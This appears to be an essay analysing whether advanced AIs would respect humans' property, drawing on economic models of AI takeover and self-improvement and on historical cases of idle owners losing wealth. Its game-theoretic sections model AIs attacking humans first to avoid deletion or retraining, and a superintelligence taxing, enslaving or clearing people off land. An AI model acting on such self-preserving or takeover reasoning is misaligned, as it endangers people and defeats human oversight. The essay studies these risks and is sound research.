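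More recent work looks at AI research directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further discoveries in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself when

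*s* + *a* · *b* > 1.

Here *s* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery that follows directly from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, *a* is the percentage gain in AI capability from the same improvement, and *b* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery from a 1 per cent gain in capability. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum *s* + *ab* is 0.8 and growth slows down. If *b* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up. A shortage of chips for experiments or a need for human judgement could lower *b* again, so even AIs that can do all the research might not cause an explosion.

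Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on a common index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that each point had added about 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly four times that the threshold requires. They concluded that AI progress had not yet reached the threshold, but that the effect had been getting stronger and might reach it soon. They also stressed that both the data and the model were very uncertain.

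This supports Assadi's view of the present more than his forecast. His forecast requires the feedback to stay weak throughout the period when AIs take over human work, but the trend is towards stronger feedback. Cunningham and colleagues gave no probability to compare with his 5 to 10 per cent. They pointed out that a richer economy can pay for more chips and data, which could also accelerate progress. His figure does not cover this possibility because it assumes a fixed stock of chips. Even if progress did accelerate this way, political and regulatory limits might slow the use of the new systems.

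They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AIs might advance quickly in research while they are still poor at ordinary jobs. That could give people more time to bring AIs into shared companies and contracts. Alternatively, AIs could acquire the broad abilities all at once, from research that few outsiders had seen.

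A fast acceleration in AI progress need not produce a single ruler. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that learn from each other's advances, and finds that progress can become self-amplifying across the group even when no member could achieve this alone. Several developers might then produce very capable AIs at about the same time. No AI could be sure of overpowering the others, which is a condition Assadi's argument requires. But these AIs would have had little time to accumulate savings, debts and contracts under human law. They would need some way to divide property among themselves, and could agree on one that excluded people before much of their own property depended on that law.

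## Other reasons for the strong to leave the weak enough to live on

If AIs divided up the world's property under a rule that left people out, robbing the woman with the house and shares would give no AI a reason to fear for its own property. They might still let her live because they profit from what people make, because they prefer trade to war, or because they care slightly about people and keeping them alive takes almost none of their resources.

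### A bandit who stays

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and expects to stay there, takes less because people would soon stop producing if he took everything they made.

Suppose the people in his territory would produce 100 units a year if he took nothing, and 1 unit less for every percentage point of output he takes. If he takes a share *t*, they produce 100(1 − *t*) and his revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when he takes half.

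| Share taken | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50 per cent, the ruler also receives half of any extra output, so he would gain by spending 4 units on a road that raised output by 10, or by driving off other thieves.

The rate that maximises revenue this year may leave people too little to live on. If they need 30 units between them, a rate of 50 per cent would starve some of them and shrink later harvests. At 45 per cent they keep 30.25 and he gets 24.75, so he gives up only a quarter of a unit to keep them all alive.

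But he spares them because they work, and the woman does not. Her field will yield the same crop whoever owns it, so a ruler who can find another farmer loses nothing by taking the whole field.

### A superintelligence that taxes

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight, but people own the zinc it needs. Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time.

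In Thompson's first case, a government can still punish theft. The superintelligence will buy its zinc if it expects punishment, which it will if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by putting up with it. In the next case, the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People who have lost their zinc can move part of their production into a rival's territory, so a patient superintelligence takes only as much as they will tolerate without moving.

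In the third case, people have nowhere to go, and the superintelligence becomes a stationary bandit. If it takes everything in the first year, people have less reason to produce and it gets less from then on. It does better to tax them when

*δ* · (*A* − *L*) ≥ *A* − *X*.

Here *A* is what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *L* is what it gets in each later year, *X* is what it would get every year from a tax instead, and *δ* is its discount factor. With *A* = 100, *X* = 40 and *L* = 10, it taxes if *δ* is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be more patient than that, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safeguard, could make a powerful one more predatory. But a superintelligence that expects a rival to displace it soon may still be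 impatient, however many backups it keeps, because its future in that territory is short.

His last case allows only one encounter, so the superintelligence has no future revenue to protect. He borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Say the zinc is worth 30 units to it on delivery, and it could earn 24 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay if it values a unit on delivery at least 0.8 times as much as a unit now. But people can withhold their output only if nobody can force them to work, and a being this strong probably could.

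Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the third case. A slave-owner takes a person's output without paying the market price, and a patient owner has the same reason as a tax collector to keep that output high. He argues that a superintelligence would therefore give its slaves food, healthcare and education whenever these increased what it could extract over the long run, and would avoid torture that made them less productive. By the same reasoning, it would stop feeding a slave who was too old or ill to produce more than she ate.

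Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and it is impatient. This omits the possibility that people produce less than the superintelligence could get from the land and energy they live on. He assumes in a footnote that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable, but his inequality shows what happens if it does not. In the table, taking everything yields a full year's human output, a tax yields 40 per cent of it, and machines could earn 10 units a year on the same land after the people had gone.

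| Human output per year | Yearly tax | Lowest *δ* at which taxing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 25 or less | 10 or less | none |

If machines on the land would bring in at least as much as the tax, a superintelligence's patience doesn't protect the people living there. If the machines would bring in more, a patient superintelligence has a stronger reason to clear the land, because it will collect the difference for longer.

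If the more productive civilisation has no other use for the land, the lowest *δ* is 0.6 however little people produce. But the tax it would be protecting shrinks with their output, so if they produce almost nothing, even a small cost of keeping the planet habitable would exceed the tax.

Thompson discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, and that the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But however willing they were, they would have to offer something that a self-sufficient superintelligence could not make more easily itself or simply take.

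Only one of Thompson's cases, in which a government can punish theft, gives people a right that somebody else enforces. When a ruler taxes people, they keep the rest only as a favour, because the ruler can raise the tax to 100 per cent whenever that becomes profitable. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power to encourage investment, and that a superintelligence might likewise promise a fixed tax or a hearing before it took anything. But nobody could enforce that promise, so it would last only as long as people's investments were worth having. Competition among several superintelligences gives people more bargaining power, but mainly over property they can move. The woman cannot move her field, and if somebody takes her shares, she has no output to offer a rival.

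### Trading instead of fighting

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* deals with weaker AIs, which might defeat humanity but could also lose. At present, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from the company's can expect to be deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to attack first. People who foresee this have a reason to attack the AI before it attacks them.

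In their model, each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. Each cell gives the AIs' payoff first, then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. By attacking, an AI gets 1,000 instead of 0 if humans also attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive.

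A law against deleting AIs would make obedience less dangerous for them. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans could still exploit an obedient AI under such a law, but only on terms that gave the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone and get 3,000. This peace is fragile because it depends on how much a one-sided attack is worth. If that were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, which together exceed the 3,999 available.

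A contract not to attack each other would not protect the two sides, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. For such contracts to be worth anything, the AI must be able to keep what it earns and sue anyone who damages it or its property.

In the expanded game, each trade gives both sides 3 units and leaves them able to trade again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

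That total includes later gains at full value, though they may be worth less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is true only if trade is frequent enough. If each side discounts at 5 per cent a year and counts its gains at the end of the year, trading 84 times a year for ever is worth 5,040 now. Trading 83 times a year for ever is worth 4,980, which is less than a successful attack.

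Even with contracts, war is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack. If endless trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough. Rights for AIs make peace possible in this model, but each side still has to think the other is likely enough to choose it.

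Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites research which found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. It also describes an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The second finding is more relevant to the woman because it concerns a financial stake, not a job. But the people in both studies lived among others who still worked, and the groups were far closer in ability than people and advanced AIs would be.

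Salib and Goldstein say that their argument requires human labour to remain valuable to AIs. They think comparative advantage might keep it valuable for a long time, but acknowledge that AIs could copy themselves and so might have time to do every job.

If human labour does lose its value, the AIs' best strategy is again to seize what people have. People could still sell land and materials that AIs valued more than people did, but only until they ran out. If there were only 500 such trades, an AI would earn 1,500 from them, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people might hold AIs off for longer with a system designed to destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover.

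The peace might end even before labour became worthless. *AI Rights for Human Safety* notes that cooperation depends on there being no fixed number of trades. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, cooperation would break down in that trade, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as it does when AIs know which generation is the last.

The AIs as a group gain nothing from having the woman as a customer. The AI that sells her bread makes a profit, but she pays with her dividends, which are a claim on things that other AIs produced. If the AIs cancelled her shares and kept the bread, they would be no poorer. The baker might have some reason to object, since it would lose her business, but it could expect to sell to whoever received her dividends instead.

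Contracts give people rights that courts enforce, which is more than a stationary bandit offers. But in this model, the value of future trade with people keeps the AIs from overthrowing the courts. Without that trade, the AIs would need some other reason to uphold the woman's title, such as the fear of setting a precedent, which Assadi relies on.

### A gap in the collectors

Perhaps AIs would not need much of a reason, because sparing people would cost them so little. Some optimists argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Suppose it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap just large enough for sunlight to reach us. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius, about 6,370 km. At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, about 150 million km, sunlight spreads over a sphere with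 an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's share is therefore

*R*² / (4*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answers that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it away. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, however easily he could afford it. The stranger could sell him something for $77 only if Arnault wanted it and could not buy it for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence could probably use the sunlight to produce more of what it values than people could offer in exchange.

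Yudkowsky also doubts that AIs would be content with a modest supply of energy and leave the rest alone. Companies make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so they would replace one that settled for a single solar panel. Even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work.

Yudkowsky's comparison has a weakness, because people would be asking a superintelligence to let them keep something they already had. A better parallel might be the founder of a tiny business that Arnault has taken over, who asks him for $77 a year to avoid starving. Arnault might well agree, but out of ordinary human sympathy. Yudkowsky's point is that a superintelligence may have none, in which case its wealth would make no difference to whether it agreed.

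Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the AI must care at least a little. In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so a very slight concern for people could outweigh the gain. Responding to another post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he pointed out that humans care a little about what other agents want, even when those agents are powerless, and thought AIs might be similar. He was still far from confident, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent.

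The fewer resources an AI must give up to spare people, the slighter its concern for them can be. Suppose an AI values human survival at some fraction of everything else it could achieve, and that what it can achieve is proportional to its resources. It will spare people if that fraction is larger than the share of its resources it must give up to do so. The table gives several possible values of this share for an AI confined to the solar system. The figure for delay assumes that the AI discounts the future at 5 per cent a year.

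| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could otherwise have | Concern needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 0.000000045% | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| The Earth's matter, compared with that of the whole solar system | 0.0003% | 1 part in 330,000 |
| One day's delay to all its projects | 0.013% | 1 part in 7,500 |
| The Earth's matter, compared with that of all the planets | 0.2% | 1 part in 450 |

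An AI that could reach many other stars would lose a much smaller share of its resources by giving up the sunlight or the matter, which may be why Christiano's range extends so far down. A delay, however, would affect everything the AI plans to do. In the comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally, and that it was hard to work out how much it would have to slow down to avoid this. An impatient AI could therefore care more than enough about people to leave them their sunlight, but still be unwilling to delay its plans by a day for them.

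The sunlight figure also assumes that the AI leaves the Sun intact. According to *On eating the sun*, the Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and the theoretical limit on how much a computer can calculate rises with its mass and energy. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible might therefore take the Sun apart. Leaving it intact for people's sake would mean giving up almost all the resources in the solar system. The AI could instead dismantle the Sun and light the Earth artificially, which might take very few resources, but it would have to keep actively looking after people instead of merely leaving them alone.

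What happens to people depends on what the AI cares about as well as how much it cares. It might satisfy a slight concern for humanity by storing records of people's brains, or by keeping a few hundred people in comfortable captivity. It might also have slight preferences about people that would leave them worse off than if it were indifferent to them.

Human behaviour towards animals suggests that slight concern protects the weak only when protection costs very little. People object to cruelty, yet *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites evidence that many consumers will pay only a little more to prevent animal suffering, and notes that factory farming is common and legal. An AI with similarly slight concern for people might therefore not spare them if doing so would cost a noticeable part of its income. This is less worrying if the cost really is one part in two billion, a far smaller share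 of income than consumers would pay for better conditions on farms.

If there are many AIs, most of them might not need to care about people for people to survive. Suppose the AIs have equal incomes and sell sunlight to each other. If one AI in a thousand spent a millionth of its income on people, that would be a billionth of all income, about twice the fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth. The other AIs would sell these AIs the light at the market price, as long as they had not already taken the Earth apart.

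People helped out of this kind of sympathy have no right to the help. The woman could lose her support if the AI providing it changed its mind, went bankrupt or handed its business to a less sympathetic successor. An AI that wanted to help her permanently could give her property outright, or put it in a trust that other AIs would enforce. She would then have a survival-securing right, but only if those other AIs enforced the property titles of people who produce nothing.

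### Ems with human relatives

Emulations might care about humans more than an AI that gives them one part in a billion of its concern. An em copied from the woman's brother would remember growing up with her, and could hardly see her as a member of an alien species. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson relied partly on such social ties.

These ties might reach very few people. Suppose that most ems descended from a thousand especially productive humans, each of whom had 150 relatives and friends. At most 150,000 people would then have a tie to one of these ems, or about one in 50,000 of those now alive. The woman would probably not be among them, and would have to hope that ems who loved their own families also cared about hers.

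The difference in speed would strain the ties that did exist. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, an hour's lunch with his sister would last about six weeks. He could slow himself down for it, but he would miss six weeks of work and company with other ems. After one human year, he would have lived a thousand years since the scan and spent most of them without her.

Saving a worker's state and running fresh copies from it could preserve his affection for his sister, since each new copy would remember her as clearly as the first did. But an employer who disliked such loyalties could test for them and copy a different worker. These ems would also remain attached to the people their originals had known, who would eventually die, and not to those people's grandchildren.

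An em that protects humans out of affection, like an AI that does so out of slight concern, is doing them a favour and can stop. But affection could help to produce a right if enough influential ems had living human relatives when their society was settling its laws. Those ems might insist on a rule protecting all human owners, because a law protecting only their own families would be harder to defend to everyone else. The rule would need other supporters once those relatives had died.

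## Historical evidence: owners who stopped working within one legal order

Most countries have laws that protect the property of people who no longer produce anything. Retired people live on their houses, savings and pensions while younger and stronger people do the work, and hardly anyone proposes to rob them. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson compared humanity to these retirees and remarked that many people attribute this restraint to empathy alone and miss the economic reasons. Idle owners have not always been so safe, so history can help to separate empathy from the economic reasons.

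### Why nobody robs the retired

Nearly every worker expects to grow old. In the earlier inequality, *p*, the chance of becoming unproductive, is close to 1 for them, so a worker who voted to seize the savings of everyone over seventy would be voting against his own future interests. Retired people also have working children, who care about them and often expect to inherit. Retired people are numerous and can vote. Their money is in the same companies, banks and pension funds as everyone else's, so a government that wanted to seize only their share would have to separate it from the rest.

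Only the last of these reasons clearly applies to the woman with the house and shares, because her name would be in the same share registers as the names of AIs. Whether *p* is high for AIs depends on whether they expect to become obsolete. Few AIs would be her relatives, and her vote would help only if people still had a say in government.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that robots could coordinate around the clear difference between themselves and humans, and that present societies have no such clear difference. But a date of birth is at least as easy to check as whether somebody is human. Retirees are safe despite this clear difference because everyone who lives long enough reaches their age. No AI will ever become human, so this reason would protect the woman only if AIs saw her mainly as an owner who has stopped working, and only incidentally as a human.

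People do not always protect those who cannot work, even though anyone could become unable to work. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi regime gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric and care institutions, whom it portrayed in propaganda as a burden on those who worked. Any German could have become disabled, but awareness of that risk prevented very little of the killing. Protests by relatives and clergy helped bring about an official halt, but staff then went on killing patients with drugs and starvation.

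### A pension that was not property

Much of what retired people live on is not legally their property. Ephram Nestor moved from Bulgaria to the United States in 1913. From December 1936 to January 1955, he and his employers paid the tax that funds Social Security, the American state pension, and he qualified for benefits in November 1955. In July 1956, the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Under a 1954 law, his deportation also ended his pension.

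In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Nestor's argument that the government had taken something he already owned. The vote was five to four, according to Oyez, an online archive of the court's cases. The majority contrasted Nestor with the holder of a private annuity, whose right rests on a contract and the premiums she has paid. Social Security benefits depended instead on a worker's earnings record and on rules that Congress had expressly reserved the right to change. The majority reasoned that treating these benefits as "accrued property rights" would take away the flexibility the system needed.

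The Constitution still forbade completely arbitrary cuts, but the majority thought Congress could reasonably stop paying people who lived abroad and would not spend the money in America. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, wrote that no private insurer could have treated a customer who had paid all his premiums this way. He thought Congress could close the scheme to new members but had to keep its promises to existing ones.

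Few voters could have expected to be deported as former Communists, so they had little reason to see Nestor's loss as a threat. But the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted the holding from his case when it upheld a law that reduced disability benefits for people who also received workers' compensation. Assadi relies on this kind of precedent effect, but too few people foresaw it to save Nestor's pension.

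If governments paid everyone an income out of taxes on AI companies, people who lived on it would be in much the same position as Nestor. Shares would give the woman a stronger legal claim, but they would not protect her from taxes or inflation, which in the twentieth century took far more from idle owners than any dispute over ownership.

### What taxes and war left of large fortunes

Britain's hereditary peers were among the richest idle owners in the world. The historian David Cannadine thought that Britain's landed class declined steadily from a peak of wealth, power and status in 1870, according to the London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. But records of what people left when they died suggest that peers' fortunes shrank only after the First World War, long after farmland had begun to lose value (Bond and Morton, 2024, *A reconsideration of the economic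 decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*).

Parliament taxed these fortunes when their owners died. The top rate rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1920 and 80 per cent by 1950. The peers could no longer prevent this because Parliament had removed the House of Lords' power to block tax laws in 1911, after the Lords rejected a budget.

In today's money, the average estate a peer left fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. It recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. At the lowest point, peers had lost about three-quarters of their recorded wealth, but most could still live well on what was left. The average peer never had to work, according to a note in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which uses the same kind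 of records.

The real loss was probably smaller. If an 80 per cent tax fell on a whole fortune twice, only 4 per cent would remain, so families had a strong reason to put property into trusts or give it away before they died. Bond and Morton compared the effects of the tax rate when a peer inherited and the rate when he died. After they allowed for the general decline in the wealth of Britain's rich, only the rate at death was associated with smaller estates. This fits avoidance better than it fits a smaller inheritance. *Survival of three large agricultural estates on the north Hampshire–south Berkshire border* notes that historians disagree about how far death duties caused the great land sales after 1918.

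There is also a bias in the other direction. Bond and Morton found no value for 940 of the 4,014 peers who died in the period. Many of these had estates in Scotland or Ireland, or held their wealth in trusts, but some may have died with too little to record.

In Paris, the rentiers lost more. Between 1872 and 1927 they made up about 10 per cent of the population and owned 70 per cent of its wealth, according to *Inherited vs self-made wealth* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2014). *The End of the Rentiers* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2017) followed Parisian estates from 1842 to 1957 and simulated heirs who lived on their inheritance for thirty years. Before 1914, an heir in the middle of the richest 1 per cent could save a third of her income from capital, spend the rest, and leave enough for her heirs to live in the same style indefinitely.

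In the 1870s, such an heir's yearly income from capital would have paid the wages of about forty average workers, but after the Second World War it would have paid fewer than two, even before tax. Wages had risen much faster than wealth, so this comparison exaggerates the danger to someone who needs to buy food rather than hire workers. Adjusted for consumer prices, wealth at death fell from its peak by about two-thirds for the richest tenth and by four-fifths for the richest 0.1 per cent.

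War losses, inflation and rising wages caused most of the twentyfold fall in rentiers' incomes, and taxes then made the fortunes much harder to rebuild. Piketty and colleagues attribute about half of the decline to taxes, because by the 1940s the state was taking about half of income from capital, compared with less than 5 per cent around 1900. But halving an income explains only a small part of a twentyfold fall. In one of their simulations without taxes, a dynasty that always saved a third of its income could afford 42 workers on the eve of the First World War and only 2.5 in 1951.

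The woman has less to fear from wages, which are falling in her economy, than from the prices of land and energy.

People in the middle of the richest 1 per cent could also lose much of their wealth before becoming poor. Suppose a smaller rentier's capital had brought in 3.5 times an average wage before 1914. If it lost value at the same rate, it would have brought in less than a fifth of an average wage after 1945, and he would probably have needed a job, a pension or help from his family. Even among the rich, many heirs after 1922 could match their inheritance only by saving from their earnings.

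### Bonds and rice fields

Inflation can wipe out an owner's savings without anyone taking her property, as it did in Germany after the First World War. During the war, the German government sold about 98 billion marks of war bonds, many of them to middle-class families. It printed money to finance the war and later to cover its deficits. By November 1923, one trillion paper marks were worth one pre-war mark, so the entire 98 billion was worth less than 10 pre-war pfennigs. A widow with 100,000 marks of bonds still owned them, but full repayment would not have bought her a slice of bread.

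The gains went to debtors, above all the government, but also farmers with mortgages and companies with loans. People who owned factories or land fared much better than those who had lent them money. In the earlier formula, the rentier's real return *r* had become so negative that no amount of bonds would have been enough to live on.

The courts and parliament later restored a little of what creditors had lost. Under laws passed in 1925, mortgage lenders could generally recover 25 per cent of the original gold value. People who had held government bonds since before July 1920 could eventually receive 12.5 per cent of the face value, but the state chose by lottery whom to repay each year and spread the payments over three decades, too long for an elderly widow to wait. Many people like her sold their furniture, took in lodgers, looked for work or lived on public relief. The government had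 set up a special relief scheme for small rentiers in 1923.

Under a 1946 law passed during the American occupation, the Japanese government forced absentee landlords to sell it all the farmland they rented out. In most of the country, landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of rented land. The government resold the land it bought to the tenants, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent.

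The landlords received compensation, mostly in bonds, at a price based on values in 1945. Wholesale prices then rose about sixtyfold by 1949. If a landlord's field had been worth 60 sacks of rice in 1945, the same sum in cash would have bought roughly one sack in 1949. In 1953, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the price had been fair.

The government bought nearly two million hectares from more than two million of these landlords, an average of less than one hectare each. Few were idle aristocrats, and many farmed other land themselves or had another job. They also kept the right to vote, and in 1965, after years of lobbying, parliament granted them an additional payment.

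### Whether the owners could live on what remained

These cases may show that governments cut large idle fortunes but leave the owners enough to live on. Alternatively, the owners may have survived because they could work, vote or claim relief.

| Owners | How they lost wealth | What remained | What they lived on |
|---|---|---|---|
| British peers | Taxes on estates | About a quarter of average recorded wealth at the lowest point | Mostly what remained |
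| Rich Parisian heirs | War losses, inflation and taxes | Between a fifth and a third of peak purchasing power | What remained, increasingly with earnings |
| German bondholders | Inflation | Almost nothing, then up to 12.5% of face value for long-term holders | Work, relief and relatives |
| Japanese landlords | Forced sale and inflation | Small plots, and bonds that soon lost most of their value | Farming and other jobs |

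The first reading fits the peers and the richest Parisians, but not Germany, where a widow with modest savings in bonds lost far more than an industrialist with large debts, or Japan, where most of the landlords were small. Losses depended more on what kind of property people owned than on how much. Nobody in Britain or France set the taxes according to what an idle owner needed to live on, and most peers survived because they had started with so much.

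The woman has much less to spare. Her estate of 100 units brings in 5 a year and she needs 2, so she can survive the loss of 60 per cent of it. A loss of three-quarters, as among the British peers, would leave her an income of 1.25, and a loss of two-thirds, as among the richest tenth of Parisians, would leave about 1.67. Both are below the 2 she needs. To survive a loss on the British scale, she would have to start with 160 units.

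The second reading becomes more convincing below that point. German savers and Japanese landlords could work for a living, and they could vote, so politicians could not entirely ignore them. China's land reform, which began at about the same time as Japan's, suggests how much political standing mattered. The Communist government also took land from landlords and gave it to the people who farmed it, but it treated the landlords as a hostile class and encouraged villagers to denounce them. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to a few million. The 1950 law still gave landlords a share of land so that the survivors could support themselves by their own labour. This would not have helped the woman, because her labour would not feed her.

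The four losses in the table also did less harm to production than one might expect from the precedent argument. France grew quickly for three decades after the Second World War, with much lower inequality than before, and Japan's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for long periods after the mid-1950s. As in Russia after War Communism, people resumed working and investing even though idle owners did not get their wealth back. Postwar rebuilding explains part of this growth, but it is hard to believe that taking from idle owners had frightened productive ones very badly. Assadi could fairly reply that high taxes under general rules are far less alarming than the total expropriation of one group.

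### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Beren, who writes a blog about AI, argues in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that aristocracies would have lost their position even without heavy taxes. Before industrialisation, landowners held nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had a minor role at best, because other people had built the factories and railways that produced the new wealth.

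He gives several reasons why owning the old economy was not enough. Capital changed its form, and knowing how to manage farmland was little help in judging a steelworks. Landowners could have spread their money over the whole economy, but most of the growth came from new firms that they could not easily invest in. Somebody who buys a broad share fund today has a similar problem, because the fund mostly holds companies that are already large. Landlords also could not charge a factory owner the full value of a site, since only the factory owner knew how much he could make there. The factory owner kept the difference and reinvested it.

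French estates offer some support for Beren's view. Aristocrats' share of the largest estates in Paris rose until 1857, according to Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*. Aristocratic fortunes then declined while industrial and financial ones grew, decades before France taxed wealth heavily. In Britain, peers as a group kept up with the rest of the rich. This is weaker evidence against Beren than it seems, because wealthy businessmen received new peerages and their fortunes hid the decline of the older landed families between the wars, according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*.

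A shrinking share need not make the old owners poorer. If it halves in every generation while the economy triples, then after ten generations they own about 0.1 per cent of the economy but are 58 times as rich as when they started. Beren accepts this, and thinks many descendants of aristocrats live no worse than they would have without industrialisation, and that people in an AI economy might live much better than they do now. He makes an exception if AIs come to compete with people for the same energy and materials.

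Readers of his post disagreed about what the aristocrats' fate showed. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that lasted, and asked about the French royal family and the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912. Both have a point, because industrial growth by itself left noble families with plenty to live on, while revolutions killed some nobles and took everything from many others.

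The comparison also depends on newcomers being able to save. Industrialists and workers reduced the aristocrats' share because they kept some of what they earned. In a Malthusian economy, an em's wages barely cover its running costs, leaving it little to invest, so the original owners might keep a large share for much longer. AIs that earned more than they cost to run, and could keep the difference, would overtake human owners sooner. Under Assadi's proposal, the savings that give AIs a reason to defend property would therefore also reduce the human share of it.

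Beren's last argument, which bears more directly on survival, is that shareholders rarely know much about the companies they own, and managers make nearly all the decisions. The problem would be worse if the managers were AIs that thought faster than the shareholders and worked in industries that no human understood. Managers who pay themselves more and shareholders less can take the woman's income even while she still legally owns her shares.

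## Historical evidence: weaker peoples facing more productive societies

The peers, bondholders and landlords who lost their wealth lived under the same laws as the people who took it. If advanced AIs arrived suddenly, humans might be more like a nation facing foreign conquerors. Filan had the impression that conquerors have often seized land and enslaved the inhabitants. Assadi thought this was exaggerated. He said that even the Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble status, because it made Mexico easier to run.

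### Foragers and the first farmers

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats the spread of farming as a change that nobody chose. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

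Ancient DNA broadly supports this account for Europe, although regions differed a great deal. Farmers whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey replaced most of Britain's population about 6,000 years ago, while foragers around the eastern Baltic survived for much longer. In parts of central Europe, farmers and foragers lived near each other for some 2,000 years.

Nobody knows what rights the farmers and foragers recognised, who enforced them, how many foragers died or what losses the farmers suffered in the fighting. DNA can show that one population replaced another, but researchers cannot easily tell from it whether people were killed, died of disease or had fewer children. The foragers who survived either lived on land that farmers did not want or became farmers themselves. For the woman with the house and shares, the equivalents would be having land that AIs had no use for or accepting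 upgrades that made her productive again.

### Princes who were useful to an empire

Under British rule, several hundred hereditary princes governed about two-fifths of India. Britain recognised their thrones and territories in treaties and other agreements, and the British army protected them from invaders and often from their own subjects. In return, the princes gave up control of their foreign policy, and many paid for troops. Assadi cites them as evidence that conquerors need not take everything, since some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

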